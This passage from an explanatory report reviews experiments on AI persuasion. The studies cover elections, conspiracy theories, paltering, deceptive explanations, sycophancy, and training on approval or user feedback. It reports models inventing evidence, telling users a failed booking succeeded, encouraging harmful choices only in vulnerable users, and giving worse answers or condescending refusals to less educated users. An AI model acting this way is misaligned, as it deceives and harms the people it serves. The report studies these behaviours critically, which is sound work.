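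Each difference combines the effects of two opposing models, so it overstates what one conversation does. The share of participants choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points after one with the pro-Carney model. All these figures also measure stated intentions, not votes. In *Science*, the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* described the chatbots in this study and the British one as effectively but not extraordinarily persuasive. That seems fair for the American results but perhaps slightly understates the others.

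The American conversations also affected how likely people said they were to vote. Supporters of a candidate rated their chance of voting about 2.5 points higher after talking with a model that argued for that candidate. Talking with a model that argued for the opponent did not significantly lower it. In Canada, the overall effect on people's stated chance of voting was not significant.

To test whether facts mattered, Lin and colleagues told some of the models in Canada and Poland not to use any. The pro-Poilievre model raised the share of people choosing him by 7.2 percentage points with facts, but by only 2.5 without them. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the ban made no significant difference to vote choice, though the estimates are imprecise and the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. When the researchers compared 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying facts was among the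 strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were weaker predictors.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion exploits gaps in the models' uneven knowledge. The fact-checker was also an AI model, so a political lean in its ratings could explain part of the difference, although the researchers did test them. Whatever the cause, if rival campaigns used the same chatbot with the same instruction to be truthful, their voters would not get equally reliable information.

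### Newer models and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Unlike the earlier researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le compared the chatbots directly with a campaign advertisement.

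On immigration, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left participants with a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between a chatbot and an advertisement, so newer models may well have improved. However, the comparison favours the chatbots, because a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the model, far more than anyone can say in a minute. A campaign can also show a short video to people who would never agree to discuss the minimum wage with a machine.

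Chen and colleagues also used the instruction to present facts that had worked best in the British experiments, but this time it gave no overall advantage. On immigration in the first experiment, for example, the effect was 19.6 points with the instruction and 21.0 without it. The difference the instruction made varied widely between models, as these results from the second experiment show.

| Model | Told only to persuade (percentage points) | Told to use facts (percentage points) |
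|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the largest changes of opinion, and GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often when it was not instructed to use facts. But a chatbot may suggest an action because the person already seems convinced, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causal.

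They also criticize the Polish and Canadian evidence. Telling a model to avoid facts may make it worse at arguing in general, so the drop in persuasion does not prove that the facts were what persuaded people. This objection is reasonable, and it applies less strongly to the experiment that limited the models to human speed.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues tested whether an instruction to use facts helps, and whether prominent sources and numbers are associated with persuasion. They did not test whether conversations with more claims are more persuasive. A newer model may already make many claims when told only to persuade, in which case the extra instruction would mostly change its style. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a strong link between the number of claims and persuasion in models at least as recent, but they told all their models to provide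 information, so they could not test whether that instruction helps. Telling a chatbot to use facts is therefore not a reliable way to make it more persuasive, and a campaign would have to test the instruction on its own model. There is better evidence that the number of claims itself matters, mainly because the models lost their advantage when they had to write less.

### Personalisation

Much of the early worry about AI persuasion concerned messages tailored to each voter, and the first experiments gave conflicting results on whether tailoring worked. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found that its tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than its general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion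 using AI*, reached a similar result in two studies of controversial American issues. Francesco Salvi and co-authors found the opposite in an experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 debated participants online. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation in their much larger experiments. They put a participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on personalised conversations, and gave personal data to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

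Most studies could not reliably detect an effect that small. If participants' final ratings, after adjusting for their first ones, have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. The studies that found no benefit are therefore compatible with a small one. Salvi and co-authors' result is harder to reconcile with such a small effect, but they compared GPT-4 with human debaters. GPT-4 clearly outperformed the humans when it had personal details and did not clearly do so without them, which does not by itself show that the details helped, particularly in a small sample.

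Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas the British participants changed their opinions considerably more in conversation than after reading. Sample size is a less convincing explanation here, because on the same assumptions about 500 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 3.6 points. The older models that Argyle and colleagues used, or the way they set up the interaction, may have contributed to the different results.

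On present evidence, a campaign would gain more from a well-trained chatbot that makes many claims than from personal data on each voter. But even the chatbots without personal data in these experiments could respond to what each person wrote, so their arguments were already partly tailored. The personal data was also limited to an opinion, the reasons for it and up to nine facts such as age and party. The experiments did not test chatbots that remember months of private conversations with a person, as some commercial assistants now do.

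### How long the changes last

A campaign needs opinions to stay changed until the vote. One month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

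If opinions kept losing 60% of the remaining change every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The figures suggest instead that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts, although they come from different studies with different models. The lasting change also makes it less likely that participants only said what the researchers wanted to hear, since they would have little reason to keep pretending months later.

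Someone planning to mislead voters would do best to have such a conversation with them in the last few days before the vote, when corrections also have the least time to arrive. Getting people to have the conversation at all may be harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

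## Misleading with invented evidence and with selected facts

The political experiments mostly measured opinions on questions such as the minimum wage, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well a chatbot can make people believe something false, using conspiracy theories with little evidence behind them. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, a language model argued either for or against such a theory.

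### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. This made the comparison fairer, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, they told the model to make the most convincing case it could and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and just under ten in the fourth.

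The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model told them about classified documents and laboratory tests that had supposedly found metals in the air. Their confidence went from 49 to 99, and they wrote that everyone needed to stand up and demand change. Few people moved that far. Belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 8% of those who heard the case for it.

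In the second experiment, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It misled them just as readily. Belief rose by about 12 points or fell by about 13.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth had no built-in advantage in these two experiments. This is roughly right, but none of the experiments had a group that talked to a neutral model or to no model at all. Random assignment is therefore better evidence for the gap between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment, than for how much of it came from raising belief in one group and how much from lowering it in the other. If rating a theory a second time raised everyone's belief by two points, the model would have raised belief by 11.6 points and lowered it by 14.1. Some of the theories may also be true. Participants named the moon-landing hoax, but also the idea that COVID-19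 came from a laboratory, which remains an open question. Someone who becomes more confident of a laboratory origin has not necessarily made a mistake, although a model that supports it with invented documents is still misleading them.

In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theories. They also found the misleading model more informative and more cooperative, and considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation in favour of a theory and by 0.37 points after one against it. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading model seemed to agree with them while the other contradicted them. People sensibly judge human speakers by how fair and helpful they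 seem, but anyone who did the same here would have preferred the misleading model.

### Correcting the belief straight afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. In the first experiment, belief dropped by about 18 points, to a few points below where it had started. The second experiment gave a similar result.

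So people can give up a false belief they formed a few minutes earlier. But the conditions for correcting it were close to ideal. The correction reached everyone at once, answered the exact claims each person had heard, and came with an admission from the researchers that the first model had misled them. A campaign would not make that admission, and a fact-checker cannot read the pensioner's private conversation about the water plant. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they now knew which answer the researchers considered right.

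The experiments do not show how long the false belief would have lasted, because the researchers could not ethically send people home still holding it. The best available guide is the political experiments, in which about a third or slightly more of the change remained after a month.

### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers tested a truth constraint. They withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told the standard GPT-4o that its arguments must always be accurate and truthful. An AI model again scored the claims for accuracy, and the researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 out of 100 as false.

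Under the truth constraint, only 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories were false. (An earlier version of the paper, which scored every claim the model made, gave a figure of 19.7% for the first experiment.) The gain in belief was 4.55 points, down from about 12 in the second experiment. The model that argued against the theories was almost as persuasive as before, at about 11 points, so this time the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

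Part of the improvement came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations, it did not really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but turned against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. For the overall average to be an increase of 4.55 points, the other 85% must have raised belief by about 8 points. When the model kept arguing for the theory, therefore, the truth constraint reduced its effect by only about a third. This smaller reduction matters more in practice, because a campaign would soon notice a chatbot that argued for its opponents and replace it.

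The comparison between the second and third experiments is weaker than those within each experiment. Different people took part, the average participant in the third was about 11 years younger, and the researchers had not registered its analysis in advance. They also changed two things at once, so it is unclear whether demanding accuracy did more than withdrawing the permission. Still, a difference between the samples would probably have affected both sides of the argument, but only one side lost much of its effect.

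This result is compatible with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones, because that finding compares individual claims. A weak case has few true claims in its favour, but a model that is allowed to invent evidence can always add more claims. A truth constraint should therefore do the most good where the facts are one-sided, as with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. On the minimum wage, where each side has plenty of real evidence, it might make a persuader only slightly less effective. The water plant also has many true points in its favour, so the constraint would probably do little to limit the campaign's chatbot.

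In the experiment, GPT-4o left out most of the falsehoods when its instructions required it to, so it could distinguish most of them from facts. A company that wanted to hold its public chatbots to a similar rule could at least build on that ability.

### How true statements support a false conclusion

Costello and colleagues attribute the gain that remained under the truth constraint largely to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They point out that even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the model raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. This is some evidence of paltering, but the most accurate conversations may have been about the theories with the most truth in them.

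A newspaper headline shows how paltering works. American University's *Insights and Impact* describes a *Chicago Tribune* story, seen by millions of people, about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The doctor did die, but probably not because of the vaccine.

A chatbot could do the same with far more material. Suppose that a million people in their fifties receive a harmless vaccine, and that one in 250 people of that age dies in an ordinary year. About 153 of them would die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence (1,000,000 × 1/250 × 14/365). A chatbot could then tell a worried user that more than 150 people died within two weeks of their injection, that some of them had seemed perfectly healthy, that their doctors reported the deaths, and that the health authority is investigating. These statements would all be true, but they suggest the false conclusion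 that the vaccine kills people because the chatbot left out that about 153 of these people would have died in those two weeks anyway.

Checking these claims one by one would only give the user more reason to trust the chatbot. To see how they mislead, she would have to ask how many deaths to expect without the vaccine, and people who have never studied statistics may not think of that question.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often language models palter, or mislead with selected facts, and how much harm this does. One example is an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. In a simulated shop, people could see only the prices of the products and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else before choosing one. The researchers scored how well each choice served the buyer, and estimated how much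 each kind of misleading language lowered the score.

| Kind of statement | Loss to the buyer before training on user approval | Loss to the buyer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Claims without evidence | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Training the assistant on user approval thus made its paltering nearly twice as harmful to buyers, and clearly worse for them than claims without evidence. The assistant also paltered much more often after this training. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, did not palter on one set of political questions, but did so in 19% of its answers when the same questions came with a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint attached.

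These measurements are rough. The assistants in the shop were small models that are now old, and another AI model classified which of their answers contained paltering or other misleading language. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. If people looking for misleading answers cannot agree on which ones they are, a customer who reads an answer once will often miss the problem.

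### Explanations that support a false verdict

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer can also give reasons to believe it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much such explanations add to the effect of the answer alone. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of these labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.

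| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone (points) | Further effect of an explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Adding an explanation made a wrong verdict almost 50% more effective. It was easier to make people doubt true news than believe false news. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign. Even if the tour was real, it would not show that anyone had announced an event of that name.

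Some participants seem to have noticed when an explanation did not logically support the verdict. Their belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower in those cases than when the explanation did support it. For true headlines the difference was not significant. Danry and colleagues suggest that lessons in logic could help people resist deception. Such lessons might help a little, but anyone set on deceiving people can generate several explanations and keep the most logical one.

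Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison needs caution because the researchers had not planned it in advance, and because an honest explanation often confirms what someone already believes, which leaves less to change. But GPT-3 is many generations old, and current models write much better explanations.

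Spotting an invented detail may not be enough to protect someone either. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 602 people read short AI-written arguments on subjects such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. When an argument went against the reader's existing view, invented or selectively presented evidence changed opinions more than a purely factual argument did. Such evidence moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time.

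The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but thought the general picture was still possible without it. Another strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars but became neutral after reading an argument for it, while still doubting the argument's emissions figures.

### Newer models, and what people would post

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues had 1,272 participants and used four of the best models available in early 2026, with their default safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had complied almost every time, so a company can evidently make its models decline such requests. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have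 changed.

A refusal also depends on the model recognising that the request is harmful. This is easy when someone asks it to argue that the moon landing was faked. But a request to present the facts in favour of a new water plant looks like ordinary advocacy. In the political experiments, GPT-5 readily argued for policies.

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment also wrote the social media post they would make about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. They were less willing to post the false claims than to believe them, and fear of looking foolish is a plausible reason. Stated intentions don't prove how people would behave outside the experiment, but if they behave the same way, false beliefs from chatbots will spread from person to person more slowly than the changes in belief suggest. This reluctance does not protect the believer,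 though, because the pensioner can act on a false belief when she votes, or send her savings to a fraudster, without telling anyone.

### Who changes their mind most

Costello and colleagues looked for the people the models moved most by pooling the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had argued its assigned side. They used a causal forest, a statistical method that sorts people by many traits at once and compares the two kinds of conversation among similar people. Trust in AI mattered most. People with more schooling moved slightly less, and age had no reliable link with how far people moved.

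This method measures how far a model can move someone's beliefs in either direction. A person who trusts AI loses more from a misleading chatbot but also gains more from an accurate one, so the result shows who is easy to persuade, not necessarily who is bad at telling true from false. By contrast, the models had more trouble talking people with a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories out of a theory than into one.

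Other studies found different patterns. Yeo and colleagues found that trust in AI made no significant difference, while familiarity with the subject and cognitive reflection both protected people. Cognitive reflection is the habit of questioning one's first answer, which researchers measure with short puzzles. Danry and colleagues found no significant protection from it. In their experiment, people who said they knew more about a subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation. Trust in AI made wrong verdicts more effective but did not add to the effect of the explanations. People talked with a model in one study, read an argument in another and received a fact-checker's verdict in the third, so a trait that helps with one task may not help with the others.

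These experiments therefore give little support to the common idea that old or less educated people are much easier to mislead, at least in a single conversation. But they probably missed many of the people who would have the most difficulty. Costello's participants all used a desktop or laptop and had to pass several written screening questions, and about 94% of Yeo's had a university degree. People with dementia or very little English would rarely appear in such samples.

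Being easy to persuade is also different from having limited means to check a claim. Participants gave their new ratings immediately, before they had much chance to check anything. Two people might both move by 13 points, but one might then call a friend who knows the subject and be corrected, while the other has nobody to ask and is still misled a week later. The experiment would record the same change for both.

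The pensioner's age, 78, does little to predict whether the campaign's chatbot will persuade her. Her trust in it is probably a better predictor. The misleading conversations also raised people's trust in AI, so one successful deception might make the next one easier, but the researchers did not test this with a second misleading conversation.

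## How training and competition produce misleading answers

The campaign that runs the pensioner's chatbot has a motive to mislead her. An ordinary chatbot that nobody has told to take sides could also give her a convincing but false answer, because of how its developers trained it. A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward a model for getting them right. They usually have no such check for a question about a water plant, so they reward answers that people like.

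### Training on human approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, raters judge many of the model's answers. Next, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, because paying people to read every answer would cost too much. Finally, the language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

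A rater with a few minutes per answer will miss some errors, and may prefer long, assertive or flattering answers. The reward model learns these preferences along with the rater's better judgements. The language model can then raise its score by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose a model answers a share q of questions correctly, and raters approve a share a of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is qa + (1 − q)f. If q is 50%, a is 80% and f is 40%, the approval rate is 60%. Raising accuracy by ten points adds 4 points of approval, while persuading raters to approve ten points more of the wrong answers adds 5. The advantage of persuasion grows as raters approve more wrong answers. Once they approve 65% of them, another ten points of accuracy adds only 1.5 points of approval, because raters hardly distinguish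 right answers from wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues tested this with small models that are now old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters accepted.

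| Task | Before training on approval | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before. In the first reading test, the raters' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The raters used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. One trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read and passed every test the raters wrote.

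In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this training. The model had seen only the start of each passage, which was too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model had seen none of the passage, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. When they kept the original set-up, the model's score rose while its accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. When they used a newer model and let it and the reward model see the whole passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

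So the original experiment is poor evidence about what careful developers would get. The raters did accept more wrong answers, but perhaps only because the model had no way to learn the right ones. The replication is also partial, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. Their paper should have mentioned the limit, but they have a point. Someone who rates an answer about the pensioner's property tax probably has not seen the county's tax tables, and the model may not have seen them either. Training on approval seems most likely to teach a model to bluff on questions like this. Even then, the training may not make the model less accurate. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages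 again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall during training.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with people. This tendency, called sycophancy, includes repeating a user's mistakes, adopting her political views and withdrawing a correct answer when she doubts it. Training on approval may encourage it, because a rater who holds a false belief will tend to mark down an answer that contradicts it. How much sycophancy comes from this training is less clear, since a model may also pick up the habit from its original training text.

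If a chatbot confirms the pensioner's mistaken belief about her discount, she may try to check the answer by asking whether it is sure. But if the chatbot backs down from right answers as readily as from wrong ones, she cannot tell from its reply whether its first answer was right.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared neutral chatbot replies with manipulative ones in eleven scenarios. They readily objected when a chatbot agreed with a user without justification, but they often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they relied on AI and doubted their own judgement. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or convenient. The study is small, and it probably made sycophancy easier to notice than it is in daily use, where people do not see a neutral reply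 next to the flattering one.

### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train models on feedback from their users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which costs nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why this is riskier than using paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users often reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so the model can learn which tricks work on people like them.

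Researchers trained Llama 3, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, they made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

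In another setting, simulated users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. At first, all the users rewarded encouragement to give in, and the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users reward it, and gave these users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

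Training a model to earn thumbs-up can favour giving harmful advice only to vulnerable users. Suppose, using invented figures, that two users in 100 are vulnerable, and that harmful advice raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 90% among them but lowers it from 70% to 40% among the other 98. Giving harmful advice to everyone would cut the overall share by 28.6 percentage points. Giving it only to the two vulnerable users would raise the share by 0.8 points, so a model that can tell the two groups apart would score highest.

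The company also can't see this harm in an average. Suppose 1% of answers were harmful before training, and afterwards the rate is still 1% for the 98 users but 80% for the other two. The overall rate is (98 × 1% + 2 × 80%) / 100, or about 2.6%. Two people receive harmful advice most of the time, but the average looks like a minor fault spread across all users.

The company may not notice this small rise. If its test questions contain no sign of a vulnerable user, it will measure 1%, as before. If it reads the conversations of 50 users chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them is vulnerable (0.98^50). Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no differently from the original model. Separate averages for each age group would not help much either if, as in the conspiracy experiments,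 age has little to do with how easily people are persuaded.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and some behaved in ways that few people would. The researchers also chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people are vulnerable. But the method requires only that some people are vulnerable, and 2% of a billion users would be 20 million. Chandna and colleagues, including Micah Carroll, who also co-led this study, say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products.

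### Users who seem less educated

A model can also give some people worse answers without being trained on their feedback. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 by putting a short invented biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. As a control, each model also answered the questions without a biography.

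On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did worse for less educated users but GPT-4's losses were too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy usually fell most for users with both little schooling and limited English. For highly educated users, country of origin made almost no difference with GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

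Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused such users less than 2% of the time. In 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, Claude's language was condescending or mocking, and sometimes it imitated broken English. It refused to answer some of these users' questions on subjects such as nuclear power and women's health, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

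Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may have absorbed prejudices against non-native speakers from their training text, or raters who knew little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistaken beliefs. Refusals may have a different cause, since a model penalized for misinforming people may learn not to answer when the user seems likely to misunderstand. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations are correct.

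The experiment also exaggerates what most users would experience. Few people give their biography before asking a science question. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which tended towards caricature, and the models being tested may have responded to heavily stereotyped ones by role-playing. All the questions were in English, so the experiment does not show how the models would answer a Somali speaker who wrote in Somali. The three models are several generations old. However, chatbots increasingly remember what users have told them, so a current one may have a record of the pensioner's schooling from an earlier conversation.

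### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Just as developers can train a model on what people like, a shop can train one on sales and a campaign can train one on votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects honesty in three simulated markets. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, election statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

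For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. They did not directly reward false claims, and they told the models to remain truthful.

They then compared each trained model with its untrained original on 1,024 new items per market. The table shows the results of the second method. An untrained model would win half the votes against a copy of itself, so a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55%. Another AI model identified the false claims by comparing each message with the original product description, biography or article.

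| Market | Model | Gain in votes (points) | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the false claims were small. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. The trained models also wrote more populist election statements.

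The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than this. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the search for false claims three times, but this does not show whether repeating the training would produce the same result. The rises in the election market are larger, but each is still uncertain on its own, and only Qwen's rise on social media is too large to dismiss as chance.

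Llama made fewer false claims on social media while its posts became more popular, so winning an audience does not require more falsehoods. This agrees with the political experiments, in which false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Training a model only to win does not particularly reward false claims, but it does not penalize them either, so it will not remove an invented detail that happens to please the audience.

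The audience was simulated, but in one check the gain in persuasion carried over to people. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. They did not have to find the false claims, so the check does not show whether they would have noticed them.

El and Zou expect competition to make the problem worse. Suppose a campaign gains three points if it trains a chatbot on voters' reactions and its opponent does not. Each campaign then has a reason to start, whatever the other does. If both do it, the gains roughly cancel out and voters hear more false claims from both sides, but either campaign would risk losing ground if it stopped alone.

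Customers and courts limit deceptive selling to some extent. A buyer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. Reviews offer less protection for credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. A voter misled by a campaign's claim about a water plant cannot return the plant, and if she never learns the claim was false, the campaign loses nothing by making it.

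### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

AI companies also compete with one another, partly on tests of knowledge. Most such tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that this rewards models and the companies that train them for attempting every question. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would gain p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise the average score only when p was above 50%.

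The company built such a test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 hard questions with short, exact answers, in areas such as law, health and business. Models may not search the web, and their instructions say to answer only if confident. The test measures, among other things, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

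guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

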